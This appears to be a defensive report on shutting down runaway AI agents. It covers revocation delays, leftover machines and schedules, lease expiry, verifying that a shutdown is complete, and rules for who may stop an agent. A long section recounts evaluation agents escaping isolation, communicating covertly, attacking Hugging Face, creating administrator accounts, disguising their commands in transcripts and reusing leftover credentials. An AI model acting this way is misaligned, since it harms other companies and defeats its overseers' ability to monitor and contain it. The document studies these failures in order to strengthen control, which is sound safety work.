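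A fast agent can make many calls during even a short delay. Parakhin (2026), in *The Bureaucracy of Speed*, calculates that a 60-second delay permits about 6,000 unauthorised calls at 100 calls a second. At that rate, an agent could make 4,000 calls in Deochake's 40 seconds, or 30,000 if a denial on AWS took five minutes to take effect.

Deochake claims a 90-fold improvement over OAuth, based on comparing 40 seconds with a token's full one-hour lifetime. The comparison is fair only for services that accept a token until it expires. The improvement is about 22-fold over a 15-minute token and about sevenfold over a denial that needs five minutes to take effect.

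Heartbeats are most useful when a service has lost contact with the issuer and can't receive a revocation. They also work when a sub-agent ignores orders. When Deochake told one sub-agent to ignore authentication errors and keep going, the services refused all ten of its calls.

The method has a few weaknesses:

- A thief who copies the parent's signing key can produce valid heartbeats, so the operator has to send the services a conventional revocation.
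- If a service's clock is 30 seconds slow, the maximum delay rises to 70 seconds. A fast clock causes it to refuse valid credentials early.
- Lost messages can cut off agents that are working normally. In a simulation with 10% message loss, services wrongly refused 0.15% of attempts. Reducing a heartbeat's validity from 30 seconds to ten raised this to 1.11%.

A company also can't add this check to a service it doesn't control. Billing-07's email token would still last 12 hours unless the email provider adopted heartbeats or the company put its own server between billing-07 and the provider. The operator still has to notice the problem and stop the parent. The launcher should produce the heartbeats, because if billing-07 produced them itself, it would keep its sub-agents authorised even after it ran out of control.

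### What companies report about revocation

Few companies seem able to cut off an agent quickly. Gravitee's press release *Enterprises Have Learned to Deploy AI Agents* (9 November 2026) reports a survey of 900 senior technology leaders in the United States and the United Kingdom. It found that 17% of organisations give each agent its own identity and only 6% can revoke a rogue agent's access within an hour. In the same survey, 58% had already needed to revoke an agent's access during an incident.

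The release refers to "a rogue agent's access" without specifying whether that means every credential the agent holds. A respondent whose company can disable an agent's main account might have answered yes, even if the agent's tokens at outside services would keep working. If access ends only when the last credential stops working, the share of companies that can end it within an hour could be below 6%.

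Okta's survey of security chiefs, *Global CISO Insights 2026* (2026), reports much more favourable figures, with 26% of companies able to revoke a rogue agent's access within minutes and 55% able to revoke agents' access within hours. Different respondents and questions may explain some of the gap, but a company that can act within minutes should also be able to act within an hour, so 26% and 6% are hard to reconcile. Gravitee sells agent management and Okta sells identity management, so both benefit from concern about the subject. Both surveys also rely on what leaders say their companies can do, which may differ from how long a revocation takes.

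The figures on identity are easier to reconcile. Help Net Security's *Who owns AI agent access?* (2026) describes a Cloud Security Alliance survey of 228 IT and security professionals, 36% of whom said their organisations use dedicated identities for agents. That is about twice Gravitee's 17%, but respondents could choose several answers, and a company that gives only some of its agents their own identities would count towards the 36% and not the 17%. In the same survey, 43% said their organisations use shared or generic service accounts. Those organisations can still revoke a runaway agent's access quickly, but doing so also cuts off every other program that uses the account.

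## Processes that keep running after shutdown

A persistent process is a program, schedule or service that keeps running after the agent session that started it has ended. Killing the orchestrator or revoking the agent's credentials doesn't end it, so the operator has to find each one and end it separately.

### What an agent can leave behind

| What remains | Why it continues | What ends it |
|---|---|---|
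| Virtual machine | AWS runs it, and charges for it, until somebody stops it | Stopping or terminating the machine |
| Schedule | A timer at the provider starts a function, which has its own role | Disabling the schedule |
| Queued job | Another program collects the job and runs it under a different role | Removing the job, or pausing the program that reads the queue |
| Scaling group | The group replaces machines whenever there are fewer than its target | Setting the target to zero, or deleting the group |
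| Service at another company | It runs on that company's machines | Cancelling the work at that company |

A scaling group can undo part of a shutdown. Suppose the agent billing-07 creates one with a target of two machines. If an employee terminates a machine without changing the target, AWS starts a replacement within minutes, as it would after a crash.

A webhook is a standing instruction to send a message to a web address when a certain event happens. Webhooks are easy to forget because they do nothing until that event. If billing-07 registered one that starts a recalculation after every customer payment, the first payment on Saturday would start a recalculation even though the agent stopped on Friday.

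Work that another program has already accepted, like billing-07's queued refunds, can continue even after a confirmed cancellation, because common protocols treat cancellation as a request. Zhu and Wang point out that Agent2Agent, a protocol for passing tasks between agents, guarantees an attempt to cancel but not that the work has ended.

### An emergency shutdown by tag

Suppose an employee has to shut down everything that billing-07 created. With tags, the work could go in this order:

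1. Kill the orchestrator and revoke the agent's credentials, beginning with its means of getting new ones.
2. Search for `agent-id = billing-07` in every account and region the agent could use, and save the results.
3. Disable schedules, scaling groups and anything else that starts work or recreates resources.
4. Isolate the machines by cutting off their network.
5. Copy their disks and logs.
6. Stop the machines.
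7. Search again and compare the results with the log of what the agent created.

AWS's basic tag search covers one region of one account at a time. An agent with access to three accounts and 17 regions in each could have left machines running in 51 places. A script can search them all in a few minutes, but it has to report any search that fails. If whoever runs it lacks permission to search one account, a badly written script may record the error as "no resources found". AWS also has a tool that searches many regions and accounts at once, but the company must have set it up beforehand.

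The employee has to suspend an active scaling group (step three) before stopping any of its machines (step six). Otherwise, AWS treats the stopped machine as unhealthy, terminates it and starts a replacement. By default, termination also deletes the boot disk, which may hold evidence the employee wanted to keep.

The employee can prevent new runs of the scheduled function by setting the number of copies allowed to run at once to zero. A run that has already started can continue for up to 15 minutes, the longest AWS lets a function run.

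Isolating the machines prevents them from sending anything else while the employee copies their disks as evidence. The four workers cost only about 27 cents for every ten minutes this takes. A disk copy on AWS contains the data as it was when the employee requested it, so the employee can stop the machine before the copy finishes. If a machine is causing harm through a connection that is still open, the employee should stop it immediately, even though this loses whatever is in its memory.

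A shutdown script shouldn't delete everything with the tag, because Billing-07's storage bucket has the same `agent-id` as its workers and contains the results the company wanted. The script could stop machines, disable functions and leave storage alone until somebody has looked at it. It should also show the employee the list before acting, in case an unrelated machine has the agent's tag.

### Twelve resources and nine tags

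Suppose billing-07 runs a larger session in its own AWS account, and an employee shuts it down at 4 p.m. on Friday. In a hurry, the employee searches for the tag in only one region and skips the third step. The CloudTrail log lists 12 resources created in the account during the session.

| Resource | Number in the log | Found by the tag search? | After the shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worker machines in the main region | 7 | Yes | Terminated |
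| Machines in a scaling group | 2 | Yes | Terminated, then replaced by two new machines |
| The scaling group | 1 | No, because the agent didn't tag it | Still active |
| Worker machine in a second region | 1 | No, because the search covered one region | Still running |
| Scheduled function | 1 | No, because the agent didn't tag it | Still runs every 15 minutes |

The employee terminates all nine machines that the search finds. The scaling group then starts two replacements, which leaves five resources running: the two replacements, the group, the machine in the second region and the function.

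The shutdown might look successful on a cost chart, because hourly spending fell 70% at 4 p.m., from $4.00 for the session's ten machines to $1.20 for the remaining three. At $0.40 an hour each, those three machines will have cost another $78 by 9 a.m. on Monday.

Comparing the log with the tag search reveals the rest:

missed by the search = 12 logged − 9 found = 3

created after the shutdown = 2 replacements

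still running = 3 + 2 = 5

The employee has to compare the resources' identifiers, because matching totals can be a coincidence. If the tag search had also found three old machines from September, it would have returned 12 results, the same number as the log, while still missing three of the logged resources. The agent may have deleted those three, so the employee has to look up each one to see whether it still exists.

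A second tag search would find the two replacements if the group starts its machines from a template that tags them, but it would still miss the other three resources. The 4 p.m. copy of the log includes those three but not the replacements. A newer copy includes all five but lists AWS's scaling service as the replacements' creator, so an employee who searched it only for billing-07's source identity would miss the replacements. The employee can trace them back to the group because AWS tags each machine in a group with the group's name.

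Next, the employee should delete the group together with its machines, terminate the worker in the second region and disable the function. The employee should repeat both searches about 15 minutes later, because a replacement may have been starting during the deletion and requests can take several minutes to appear in CloudTrail.

CloudTrail logs requests to AWS, so it has no entry for a script that the agent started on its own machine. By default, it also doesn't log the messages that programs put in a queue, and its built-in history goes back only 90 days. An extra disk that the agent requested together with a machine may appear only inside that machine's entry, where a simple script searching the log could miss it.

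### Work outside the account

If billing-07 used a role in the company's main account to create a machine, the log entry is in that account too. A log that covers the whole organisation includes that entry, but no AWS log shows what the agent started at another company.

Suppose billing-07 saved a workflow in the company's code repository, and the repository provider runs it every night on its own machines. The workflow has its own AWS credentials and creates worker machines from a template. If the employee deletes every resource in the AWS account on Friday evening, the workflow could create four new machines there by Saturday morning. The outside email service might also have messages scheduled for next week, which will go out even if the employee cancels the agent's token.

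The employee can start looking for such work in the orchestrator's log of tool calls and the list of the agent's credentials. Each service those credentials give access to may have pages showing active tokens, scheduled jobs and webhooks. The tool-call log contains the command that started a script, but not necessarily the requests the script sent afterwards. Records of outgoing network connections can show which companies' servers the machines contacted, but usually not what the agent asked those servers to do.

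### Expiry times and leases

An expiry time limits how long a forgotten resource can run. The `expires-at` tag on billing-07's four workers is set to 8 p.m. on Friday. If the job ends at 6 p.m. and the agent leaves the workers running, a cleanup program that checks for expired machines every 15 minutes will terminate them by 8:15 p.m. The workers will cost at most $3.60 after the job ends. Without the cleanup program, that cost would reach $100.80 by 9 a.m. on Monday.

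A lease is a short expiry time that someone has to keep renewing. The idea is much older than AI agents. Zhu and Wang cite a 1989 paper in which Cary Gray and David Cheriton used leases to manage copies of shared files.

The launcher could give each worker a one-hour lease and renew it every 20 minutes while the orchestrator is running. If an employee kills the orchestrator, the renewals stop and the workers soon end too:

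longest time left running = length of the lease + time between cleanup checks

With a one-hour lease and a check every 15 minutes, the four workers can run for at most 75 minutes after the last lease renewal, which costs at most $2.00 in total. The check stops them even if nobody remembers that they exist.

As with heartbeats, the agent shouldn't renew its own leases. Even the launcher may keep renewing them for a runaway agent, since an agent stuck in a loop looks busy. The launcher should therefore need an employee's approval to renew leases beyond a maximum total time, such as six hours.

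Expiry times can interrupt legitimate work. Suppose the recalculation takes six hours instead of three, and the cleanup program terminates the workers at 8 p.m., after five hours. If they hadn't saved their progress, the company has to pay for another six hours, which raises the job's machine cost from $9.60 to $17.60. Workers that save their progress to the storage bucket every 30 minutes would lose at most 80 cents' worth of work.

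With leases, a launcher outage can shut down machines that agents are still using. Each worker has between 40 and 60 minutes left on its lease when an outage begins, so a 30-minute outage is harmless, but a two-hour outage shuts down the machines of every agent that depends on the launcher. With four-hour leases, the agents would keep their machines through a two-hour outage, but forgotten workers could run for four and a quarter hours and cost $6.80. The longer lease is probably better for machines this cheap, but on DN42, where the average cost was $272 an hour, four and a quarter hours would have cost $1,156.

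A gentler cleanup program could stop an expired machine and wait a day before deleting it. The company would pay only for the disk during that day, and an employee could restart the machine if somebody complained. Results and databases shouldn't have short leases, because a missed renewal could destroy data the company needs.

The program also needs a rule for machines without an expiry time. In an account that only agents use, it could treat them as expired an hour after they are created. In a shared account, the same rule would terminate employees' machines, so the program should only notify someone.

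### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI had to shut down agents that had spread far beyond their assigned systems. The agents were taking part in ExploitGym, an evaluation of how well models exploit software vulnerabilities. OpenAI had meant to isolate them from the internet and from each other.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the evaluation scored their work. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety.

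The following dates come mostly from OpenAI's *Incident Technical Report*, published on 26 August.

| Date in July | Event |
|---|---|
| 5 | OpenAI takes a compromised internal service offline and revokes agents' credentials |
| 7 | Cybersecurity evaluations resume |
| 11–13 | Agents attack Hugging Face |
| 16 | Hugging Face discloses an intrusion by an unidentified attacker |
| 19 | OpenAI receives an alert about its own systems and begins stopping active ExploitGym runs |
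| 20 | OpenAI links its agents to the attack, informs Hugging Face and starts wider containment |
| 21 | OpenAI discloses its agents' role |
| 23 | Staff have reported all workloads using the main model's family as shut down |
| 25 | OpenAI stops all training and use of the main model and models derived from it |
| 29 | OpenAI shuts down another version from the same family, which it had since discovered |

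The attack on Hugging Face was over before OpenAI's containment. According to Wijk and colleagues, many of the agents' runs ended on 12 July, and Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on 13 July. On 19 July, OpenAI was dealing with newer runs that were attacking its own systems.

The alert came at 12:03 UTC, and responders began stopping the runs at 17:37. An administrator account that an agent had created at 16:48 existed until 00:55 the next day, more than seven hours after the shutdown began.

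OpenAI's responders had to do much more than stop the runs. In the first hours of 20 July, they removed 22 administrator accounts that models had created, ended six groups of containers (isolated programs) and disabled 311 repositories that the agents had used to exchange messages. They also blocked ExploitGym from starting again and began rebuilding the compromised systems. Over the following days, OpenAI shut down other work that used the same family of models and locked away the models' weights.

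In an earlier shutdown, on 5 July, OpenAI took the internal service offline, revoked the agents' credentials and kept a copy of the service's storage. The next day it brought a rebuilt version online with some of the weaknesses fixed. By 8 July, agents had reached the internet again by a different route and set up a new message board. Some of them ran on a model that OpenAI had trained while the earlier board was in use. Revoking credentials and rebuilding the service couldn't remove behaviour that the model had learned in training.

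OpenAI knew about the compromised service by then, but says its incident response leaders didn't realise how significant the agents' communication was. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on others.

Later agents could also use what a finished run had left behind. On 19 July, agents running a different model found access material that earlier agents had left in shared storage and used it to regain administrator access. A search for running programs would not have found that material.

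### Which agents took part

OpenAI identified its agents' role in the attack from preserved files, not from a label. On 20 July, its responders found Hugging Face credentials in files they had saved from an outside account that the agents had used. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials in response to an intrusion into its systems, and its investigation had found the same outside account and the address of an OpenAI server. If OpenAI's responders had deleted the files first, connecting the two cases might have taken longer.

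To work out which agents had taken part, OpenAI searched agent transcripts (records of their reasoning and actions) for the location of the main message board. It couldn't identify the agents by their credential for the internal service because many research jobs shared the same one. The search found 1,196 transcripts, 1,074 from the main model and 122 from another model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

To check how complete this collection was, Wijk and colleagues tried to trace each of 100 randomly sampled messages to the action that wrote it. They concluded that the agents in the collection were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. Because many transcripts were incomplete, the records contained only a little over 90% of that activity.

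In about 7% of the transcripts, the records were also false because agents had successfully disguised some of the commands they ran. The examples Wijk and colleagues found were small, easily recognised tests, but the team couldn't rule out better-hidden changes. They also had to rely heavily on AI agents to read the transcripts, and those agents made mistakes.

The evidence therefore supports the approximate numbers and identifies most of the agents on the board, but it doesn't list everything each agent did. The investigation stopped at 13 July, according to its own account and Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). It didn't assess OpenAI's containment measures, so the figures for what OpenAI shut down between 19 and 29 July come only from the company.

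A separate identity for each run might have helped OpenAI trace activity on the internal service faster, but there is little reason to think tags would have prevented the attack. The agents obtained administrator access to some systems, which might have let them change tags there, and the main delay was in recognising the problem. Tags on OpenAI's resources couldn't have stopped anything at Hugging Face, where the agents had run their own programs on 41 production machines.

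In its report, OpenAI promised tools to find and halt evaluations across the company by workload, type of agent or type of task. Like a tag search, these tools depend on every job having the right label. Control Room covers part of this, but would not remove an administrator account or leftover credentials.

### Checking that a retired agent has left nothing active

OpenAI found the last model version six days after staff had reported that all of the model family's workloads were shut down. Several recent proposals address the problem of proving that a shutdown is complete.

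Moon Lee's *From Revocation to Closure* (2026), a technical note from the RISU Institute, concerns agents that a company is retiring. As Zhu and Wang describe it, Lee's method compares evidence about an agent with a written specification of what must be true before the agent counts as closed. The evidence falls into four groups, which could look like this for billing-07:

- **Authority:** whether any credential still works.
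- **Execution:** whether any machine, script or function is still running.
- **Commitment:** whether any refund, email or other promised action is still due.
- **Operational state:** whether the company has dealt with the agent's stored data, settings and memory.

The method checks evidence but doesn't carry out the shutdown. Its result also depends on the specification. If the operator forgot to include the outside email service, billing-07 could pass the check while it still has messages scheduled for next week.

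Retiring an agent requires more than revoking its access. South warns that an agent with a revoked session may still be registered with the company and trusted by other services. The company should delete the agent's identity, remove its name from access lists, and transfer or shut down the resources it owns. For instance, the finance team could take over billing-07's storage bucket. The Australian Digital Transformation Agency's *Decommission*, part of a standard for government agencies, also requires agencies to shut down each agent's processes and remove or repurpose its tools, logs and resources. An agency investigating an incident should copy the logs before removing anything.

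Whoever performs a shutdown should not also verify it. A cleanup script that searches only one region, for example, would use the same incomplete search to confirm its own success. *Safe AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends an independent verifier that looks for running processes and pending tasks and confirms that access has been revoked. Neither the agents nor the software that carried out the shutdown should be able to change the verifier's criteria or records.

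The check also has to cover each target separately. *Agent Control Delivery Evidence* (2026), an IETF draft that is not an internet standard, tracks an instruction this way, so an order to stop 12 resources creates 12 items to follow up. In the earlier example, AWS confirmed nine terminations, but that left three items open and didn't account for the two replacements.

Zhu and Wang use three verdicts. The verdict is "quiescent" when the evidence shows that nothing can still act under the agent's authority, "not quiescent" when something is known to be active, and "indeterminate" when evidence is missing.

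| Part of the agent's work | Evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Machines | Searches of every account and region find none | Quiescent |
| Scheduled function | It last ran at 5:15 p.m., and its schedule is still active | Not quiescent |
| Outside email service | It offers no list of scheduled messages | Indeterminate |

The overall verdict is "not quiescent" because of the function. Once the employee disables the function, the verdict changes to "indeterminate". It can become "quiescent" only if the email provider confirms that no messages are waiting or blocks any that are.

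Separate checks can also miss work that is moving between two services. A worker may correctly report that it has sent all its refunds, and the payment program may correctly report an empty queue, while one refund is still on its way. Zhu and Wang's protocol therefore also accounts for messages between services. If the worker sent 500 refunds and the payment program can account for only 499, the employee still has to find the missing one.

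## When to stop an agent, and who may do it

An operator with a kill switch can err by leaving a runaway agent running or by stopping an agent that was doing its job. A more sensitive switch makes the first mistake rarer and the second more common. The operator therefore has to decide how much evidence to require before stopping an agent and who may judge that evidence.

Even a simple control like an escalator's stop button can go unused in an emergency, and stopping the escalator for no reason can injure its riders. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a study of how law governs the stopping of machines, describes an accident at a subway station in Somerville, Massachusetts, in February 2026. A man fell at the bottom of an escalator, and his shirt caught in the steps and tightened around his throat. Riders passed him for more than 20 minutes without pressing the marked button, until a transit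 employee stopped the escalator. He died ten days later.

### Why most stops can be wrong

Suppose a company runs 10,000 agent sessions a day and ten of them become runaways. A detector flags 90% of the runaways and 1% of the healthy sessions, and the company stops every flagged session.

runaways stopped = 10 × 0.90 = 9

healthy sessions stopped = 9,990 × 0.01 ≈ 100

share of stops that are wrong = 100 ÷ 109 ≈ 92%

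The detector wrongly flags 1% of healthy sessions. With 999 healthy sessions for every runaway, that means about ten false alarms for each real one it could catch.

Even if the detector caught all ten runaways, about 91% of the sessions it stopped would still be healthy. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1% would lower that share to 53%. The company could also use the detector only where runaways are likely. If all ten occur among the 500 sessions that have permission to create machines, checking only those 500 would still stop nine runaways but only about five healthy sessions.

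A detector can be worth having even if most of its alarms are false. If each wrong stop costs $10 in lost computing and staff time, the false alarms cost about $1,000 a day. If each runaway would have left machines on over a weekend, at a cost of $104, stopping nine saves $936, and the company would be slightly better off without the detector. If each would have run up a bill like the $6,531 on DN42, stopping nine saves almost $59,000. With these error rates, automatic stops pay for themselves when a runaway costs more than about 11 times as much as a wrong stop.

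Low false-alarm rates are hard to achieve for agents. The software engineering magazine ACM Queue says that alerts for a complete outage still work for machine-learning systems, but alerts based on quality or behaviour need thresholds that are tricky to define. TechTarget's *Why businesses need an AI agent kill switch* recommends objective measures as triggers. "More than four machines" is easier to check than "behaving strangely", but it would also stop the approved 200-machine rerun unless somebody had raised the limit first.

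### Slow, pause, restrict or kill

The operator can match the response to the strength of the evidence. The table shows four responses to an alarm about billing-07.

| Response | What happens to billing-07 | Cost if the alarm is false | What continues if the alarm is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | It can make one tool call a minute | The job takes longer | Harmful actions, less often |
| Pause | The orchestrator waits | A delay, plus $1.60 an hour for the workers | Machines and scripts it has already started |
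| Restrict | It can read data but not create, change or send anything | The job stalls at the first forbidden step | Machines and scripts it has already started |
| Kill | The operator ends its run, credentials and machines | Lost work and perhaps half-finished changes | Whatever the shutdown missed |

Suppose the company pauses each flagged session for ten minutes while an employee checks it. A pause costs about 27 cents in worker time, so the 100 false alarms cost $27 instead of $1,000. The employee's time costs more, because 109 checks at five minutes each take about nine hours a day.

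An employee who sees 11 false alarms for every real one may also stop looking closely. In The Next Web's *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing because humans stop paying attention*, Eric Brandwine of Amazon makes a comparison with an emergency room nurse who responds to every alarm on the first day but becomes less disciplined after weeks of false ones.

A second automatic check could reduce the load. If it keeps 90% of the runaways and clears 90% of the healthy sessions, the employee has 18 sessions to review, which takes an hour and a half. However, it would miss another runaway on most days. These figures assume that the two checks make unrelated mistakes, which is unlikely if both read the same log.

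TechTarget reserves hard stops for the most serious faults, where halting the damage matters more than avoiding disruption. If billing-07 is deleting customer records, the operator should kill it before reviewing the alarm. Slowing it down would be pointless if a single request could delete everything, as at PocketOS.

### Stopping in the middle of a change

Killing an agent can itself do damage. Suppose the agent billing-07 is correcting the tax on 3,000 invoices in a database, and an employee kills it after 1,200. The state of the database then depends on how the agent grouped its changes.

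If the agent put all 3,000 invoice changes in one transaction, a group of changes that a database applies completely or not at all, the database undoes the first 1,200. If each invoice had its own transaction, 1,200 invoices have the new tax and 1,800 have the old one, and a customer with two invoices might have one of each.

Rerunning the job may then make things worse. If the job adds 2% to a $100 invoice, a second run raises the total from $102 to $104.04. An instruction to set the total to $102 would be safe to repeat.

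Changes that involve two companies are harder because no single transaction covers both. Suppose billing-07 asks a payment company to refund $80, and the employee kills the agent before it records the refund. The next run finds no record and requests the refund again. The payment company can refuse the duplicate if both requests carry the same key, as in Khan's SoundGate.

The orchestrator can avoid most of this by checking for a stop order only at safe points, such as after every 100 invoices. At one invoice a second, the employee might have to wait 100 seconds. The orchestrator also needs a deadline, perhaps two minutes, after which a separate program kills the agent even if it hasn't reached a safe point. Otherwise an agent that never reached one would keep running.

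The EU's AI Act contains a version of this idea. Perez quotes its requirement that people be able to interrupt a high-risk system so that it can "come to a halt in a safe state", but points out that the law rarely specifies what a safe state is. For billing-07, a safe state could mean that every invoice in the current batch has either the old tax or the new one, and that a record shows which one each invoice has.

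### Garman's argument for prevention

Since stopping is error-prone and sometimes harmful, an operator might do better to prevent runaways. Matt Garman, the chief executive of AWS, argued for this in a blog post on 23 November 2026, which Hindustan Times' *Amazon AWS CEO Matt Garman says better engineering, not a ‘kill switch’* quotes at length. His argument has roughly these steps:

1. Promises about intentions don't create trust. Companies earn it by building systems in which "outcomes are controlled regardless of what's running inside them".
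2. Permissions are one way to control outcomes. An agent should have at most the permissions of the person operating it, and often far fewer.
3. Models sometimes act in unexpected ways, so developers have to stress-test these controls and monitor the models continuously.
4. Drivers rely on steering and ordinary brakes, and keep the emergency brake as a last resort. AI systems should work the same way.

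The first step is sound, as the Cursor user who typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING" found out.

The PocketOS deletion is good evidence for the second step, because a narrower token would have prevented it. But permissions mostly determine what an agent may do, not how much of it or how fast. A finance employee with permission to cancel invoices could cancel a few hundred by mistake in a day. An agent with the same permission could cancel all 3,000 within minutes, so it needs a rate limit that the employee doesn't.

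The third step weakens the first. If controls need constant testing because models surprise their developers, outcomes are controlled only until a model does something the controls don't stop. For example, OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents that attacked Hugging Face.

The brake comparison supports putting prevention first, but it doesn't show that a last resort is unnecessary, and Garman doesn't claim that it is. The reporter wrote, in summary, that the path to safer AI is not a kill switch, but Garman's quoted remarks still include an emergency brake.

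He also has a commercial interest. Platformer's *The CEO of AWS on why Amazon is hiring 11,000 interns* describes AWS as a business of about $150 billion a year that sells agents and is Anthropic's primary training partner. AWS provides the kind of permission controls he recommends, and a forced shutdown could interrupt services it sells. That is a reason to check his argument against other evidence, and the incidents mostly support his view on permissions.

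### An emergency stop that works

Perez, by contrast, expects failure to be normal in complex, tightly connected systems such as agents. Railways already had brakes by 1893, but that year the US Congress required interstate railroads to fit continuous ones so that the engineer could control the train's speed.

Suppose preventive controls block 99% of 1,000 dangerous actions a year, so ten get through. An emergency stop that works nine times out of ten would halt all but one of them. But if the stop's role lacks permission to terminate machines, all ten continue, and the operator discovers the fault during the first emergency.

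Kelly recommends a stop mechanism that is used in normal operation over one used only in emergencies. He gives the example of a heartbeat, where a fault cuts off a healthy agent and somebody notices at once. His company sells such a product, but any operator can apply the principle. The launcher could end every billing-07 session with the emergency procedure, including the search for leftover machines. A missing permission would then show up during routine use. This tests only sessions that have finished their work, so the operator should also occasionally stop a test session halfway through a batch.

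### Four parties with a switch

Several parties can stop billing-07, and each controls a different part of it.

| Who | What they can stop | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | The run, the machines and every credential it knows about | May not notice the problem |
| Cloud provider | The company's cloud account | Can't tell whether the finance team wanted 200 machines |
| Model provider | The agent's model calls | Can't stop the workers or the email script |
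| Government | Whatever it can legally order a company to stop | Depends on that company to carry out the order |

The operator is usually in the best position to stop an agent, because only the operator knows what it authorised the agent to do. Who should stop it is less obvious when a company buys software with an agent inside it. IT Brew asks whether the vendor or the customer's chief information officer should control the kill switch. The contract should settle this before an incident, including whether the vendor must warn the customer before stopping the agent.

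The target of an attack can also act. Perez notes that Hugging Face stopped the July intrusion without knowing where it came from. It had no authority over OpenAI's agents and didn't need any, because it controlled its own systems.

A government-ordered stop can affect many people who did nothing wrong. On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic publicly released Claude Fable 5, the US Commerce Department ordered the company to suspend all foreign nationals' access to that model and to the more restricted Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't separate its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. Mondaq's *Kill Switches In Artificial Intelligence* points out that this cut off British businesses without warning.

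According to Perez, the government has not published the order or stated its legal basis. The government pointed to a demonstrated way around the model's safeguards. Anthropic replied that the method was narrow and already known, that other public models had comparable abilities, and that nobody had shown any harm. It trained a classifier (a filter) that blocked the method, then restored access in stages, finishing on 1 July.

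Such an order would have the same effect on billing-07 as reaching a model cap. A company can prepare by having the orchestrator clean up, or by testing a second provider's model. Darren Guccione of Keeper Security, quoted in ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*, expects smaller companies to suffer most, because they are likely to depend on the same few models. Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio warns in the same article that a switch could itself cause economic harm if somebody uses it too aggressively or without clear standards.

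### A stop order from the wrong person

Perez divides the problem of stopping an agent into four parts: what can be interrupted, who may interrupt it, what evidence justifies doing so, and whose knowledge counts. Most work on kill switches concerns only the first. In September, OpenAI could have stopped its research model's run sooner but was unsure whether it should.

An agent that stops too readily is also a risk. Suppose billing-07 still has 2,400 invoices of $200 each to send when a stranger posing as the finance team emails it an order to stop. If it obeys, the company sends $480,000 in invoices late. This is plausible, because the agent on DN42 followed many suggestions from strangers. But if the operator tells billing-07 to ignore all emailed orders to stop, it will also ignore an employee who has seen something wrong.

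The operator can set up the system so that the model doesn't decide whether to stop. A message asking the agent to stop could trigger a short pause and alert an employee. Only the orchestrator would accept an order to kill the agent, and only after checking the sender's identity. A stranger could still cause repeated pauses, so the orchestrator should limit how many one sender can trigger.

A valid login alone doesn't give someone the right to stop an agent, though. Blycha and colleagues distinguish technical authorisation from legal authority in agents' own actions, and the distinction applies equally to people who stop agents. An administrator on the support team may have a password that lets them kill billing-07 but no right to decide that finance's invoices should wait. A former employee has no authority at all, even if their account still works.

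Perez lists several open legal questions, including who is responsible for a wrongful stop. A company can answer most of them for its own agents with a short written rule, such as this one for billing-07.

| Decision | Who may make it | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | Any finance or support employee, or the monitoring program | Any sign of unauthorised activity |
| Kill | The engineer on call | Requests in the log that the task doesn't explain, or harm in progress |
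| Delete stored data | The finance systems lead, with an engineer | A saved copy and a list of what will go |
| Resume | The finance systems lead | A known cause and a tested fix |

Many people may pause an agent, because a mistaken pause costs cents. Fewer people may kill one, and nobody may delete data alone. The engineer on call needs permission to act without waking a manager. Otherwise, the time it takes to stop an agent at 3 a.m. will depend on who answers the phone.

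### What lawmakers have proposed

Existing law gives little guidance on when to stop an agent or who may do it. Perez surveyed 40 instruments for governing AI in the United States, Europe, China, South Korea and Vietnam, and found binding stopping requirements in only seven. None fully specified how to coordinate a stop, what to preserve or when a system may run again.

Perez also had two language models from different laboratories classify about 1,400 reported incidents of AI harm, using rules fixed in advance. In roughly 80% of the 1,213 incidents that remained after screening, nobody stopped the system. Where a stop had been possible, the technical means were mostly missing for agents and physical systems, and the legal authority was usually missing for informational, economic and social harms. The 80% figure is probably higher than the general rate at which stops fail, because an agent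 stopped in time may never appear in a collection of harms.

Members of the US Congress proposed several remedies in 2026.

| Bill | Who it covers | Power to stop | Status in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act (House) | Large providers of the most expensive AI systems | The company, or the Department of Homeland Security after an incident | Introduced 23 July, then stalled |
| AI Emergency Button Act (Senate) | Companies that sell advanced models in the US | The company | An objection blocked fast-track passage on 16 September |
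| Frontier Act (House) | AI developers, with duties that depend on their size | The commerce secretary, in case of "imminent catastrophic risk" | Introduced in July |
| Stop Rogue AI Act (House) | Organisations that use agents, through guidelines | None | Introduced 15 September |

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) covers stopping in the most detail. It applies to companies that operate an AI system developed with more than $100 million of computing, or a product that incorporates one. The company must also offer the technology to others and have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. The department could revise these definitions annually.

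Such a company would have to be able to stop the model's output, cut off users, suspend particular accounts and shut the system down. The department would also consider requiring graded responses, from slowing the model or disabling one capability to moving its work to a backup or an earlier version.

The department could order a stop once it determines that one of these "covered incidents" has occurred:

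- Somebody or something interfered with a lawful order to shut the system down.
- The system's unintended conduct killed at least ten people or caused at least $100 million in damage.
- The system hid a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- The system pursued a goal that its developer or operator didn't intend.

The company would have to preserve the model's weights and records, notify users where feasible and confirm that it had carried out the order. The department would then verify this itself, which is sensible because a company's confirmation can prove little. The company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, but the order would stay in force in the meantime. Ignoring the order could cost the company up to $20 million a day.

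The sponsors' press release, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI* (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, 2026), describes a power to stop systems that "can cause catastrophic harm". The bill's text is narrower because it requires an incident to have already occurred, but also broader because the last two kinds of incident have no minimum level of harm.

The bill also excludes "red-teaming or other structured testing", so it is unclear whether it would apply to the Hugging Face attack. The agents were taking part in a test, but they attacked another company's production machines. The draft is dated 13 July, eight days before OpenAI disclosed its agents' role, so the exclusion can't have been written with that case in mind.

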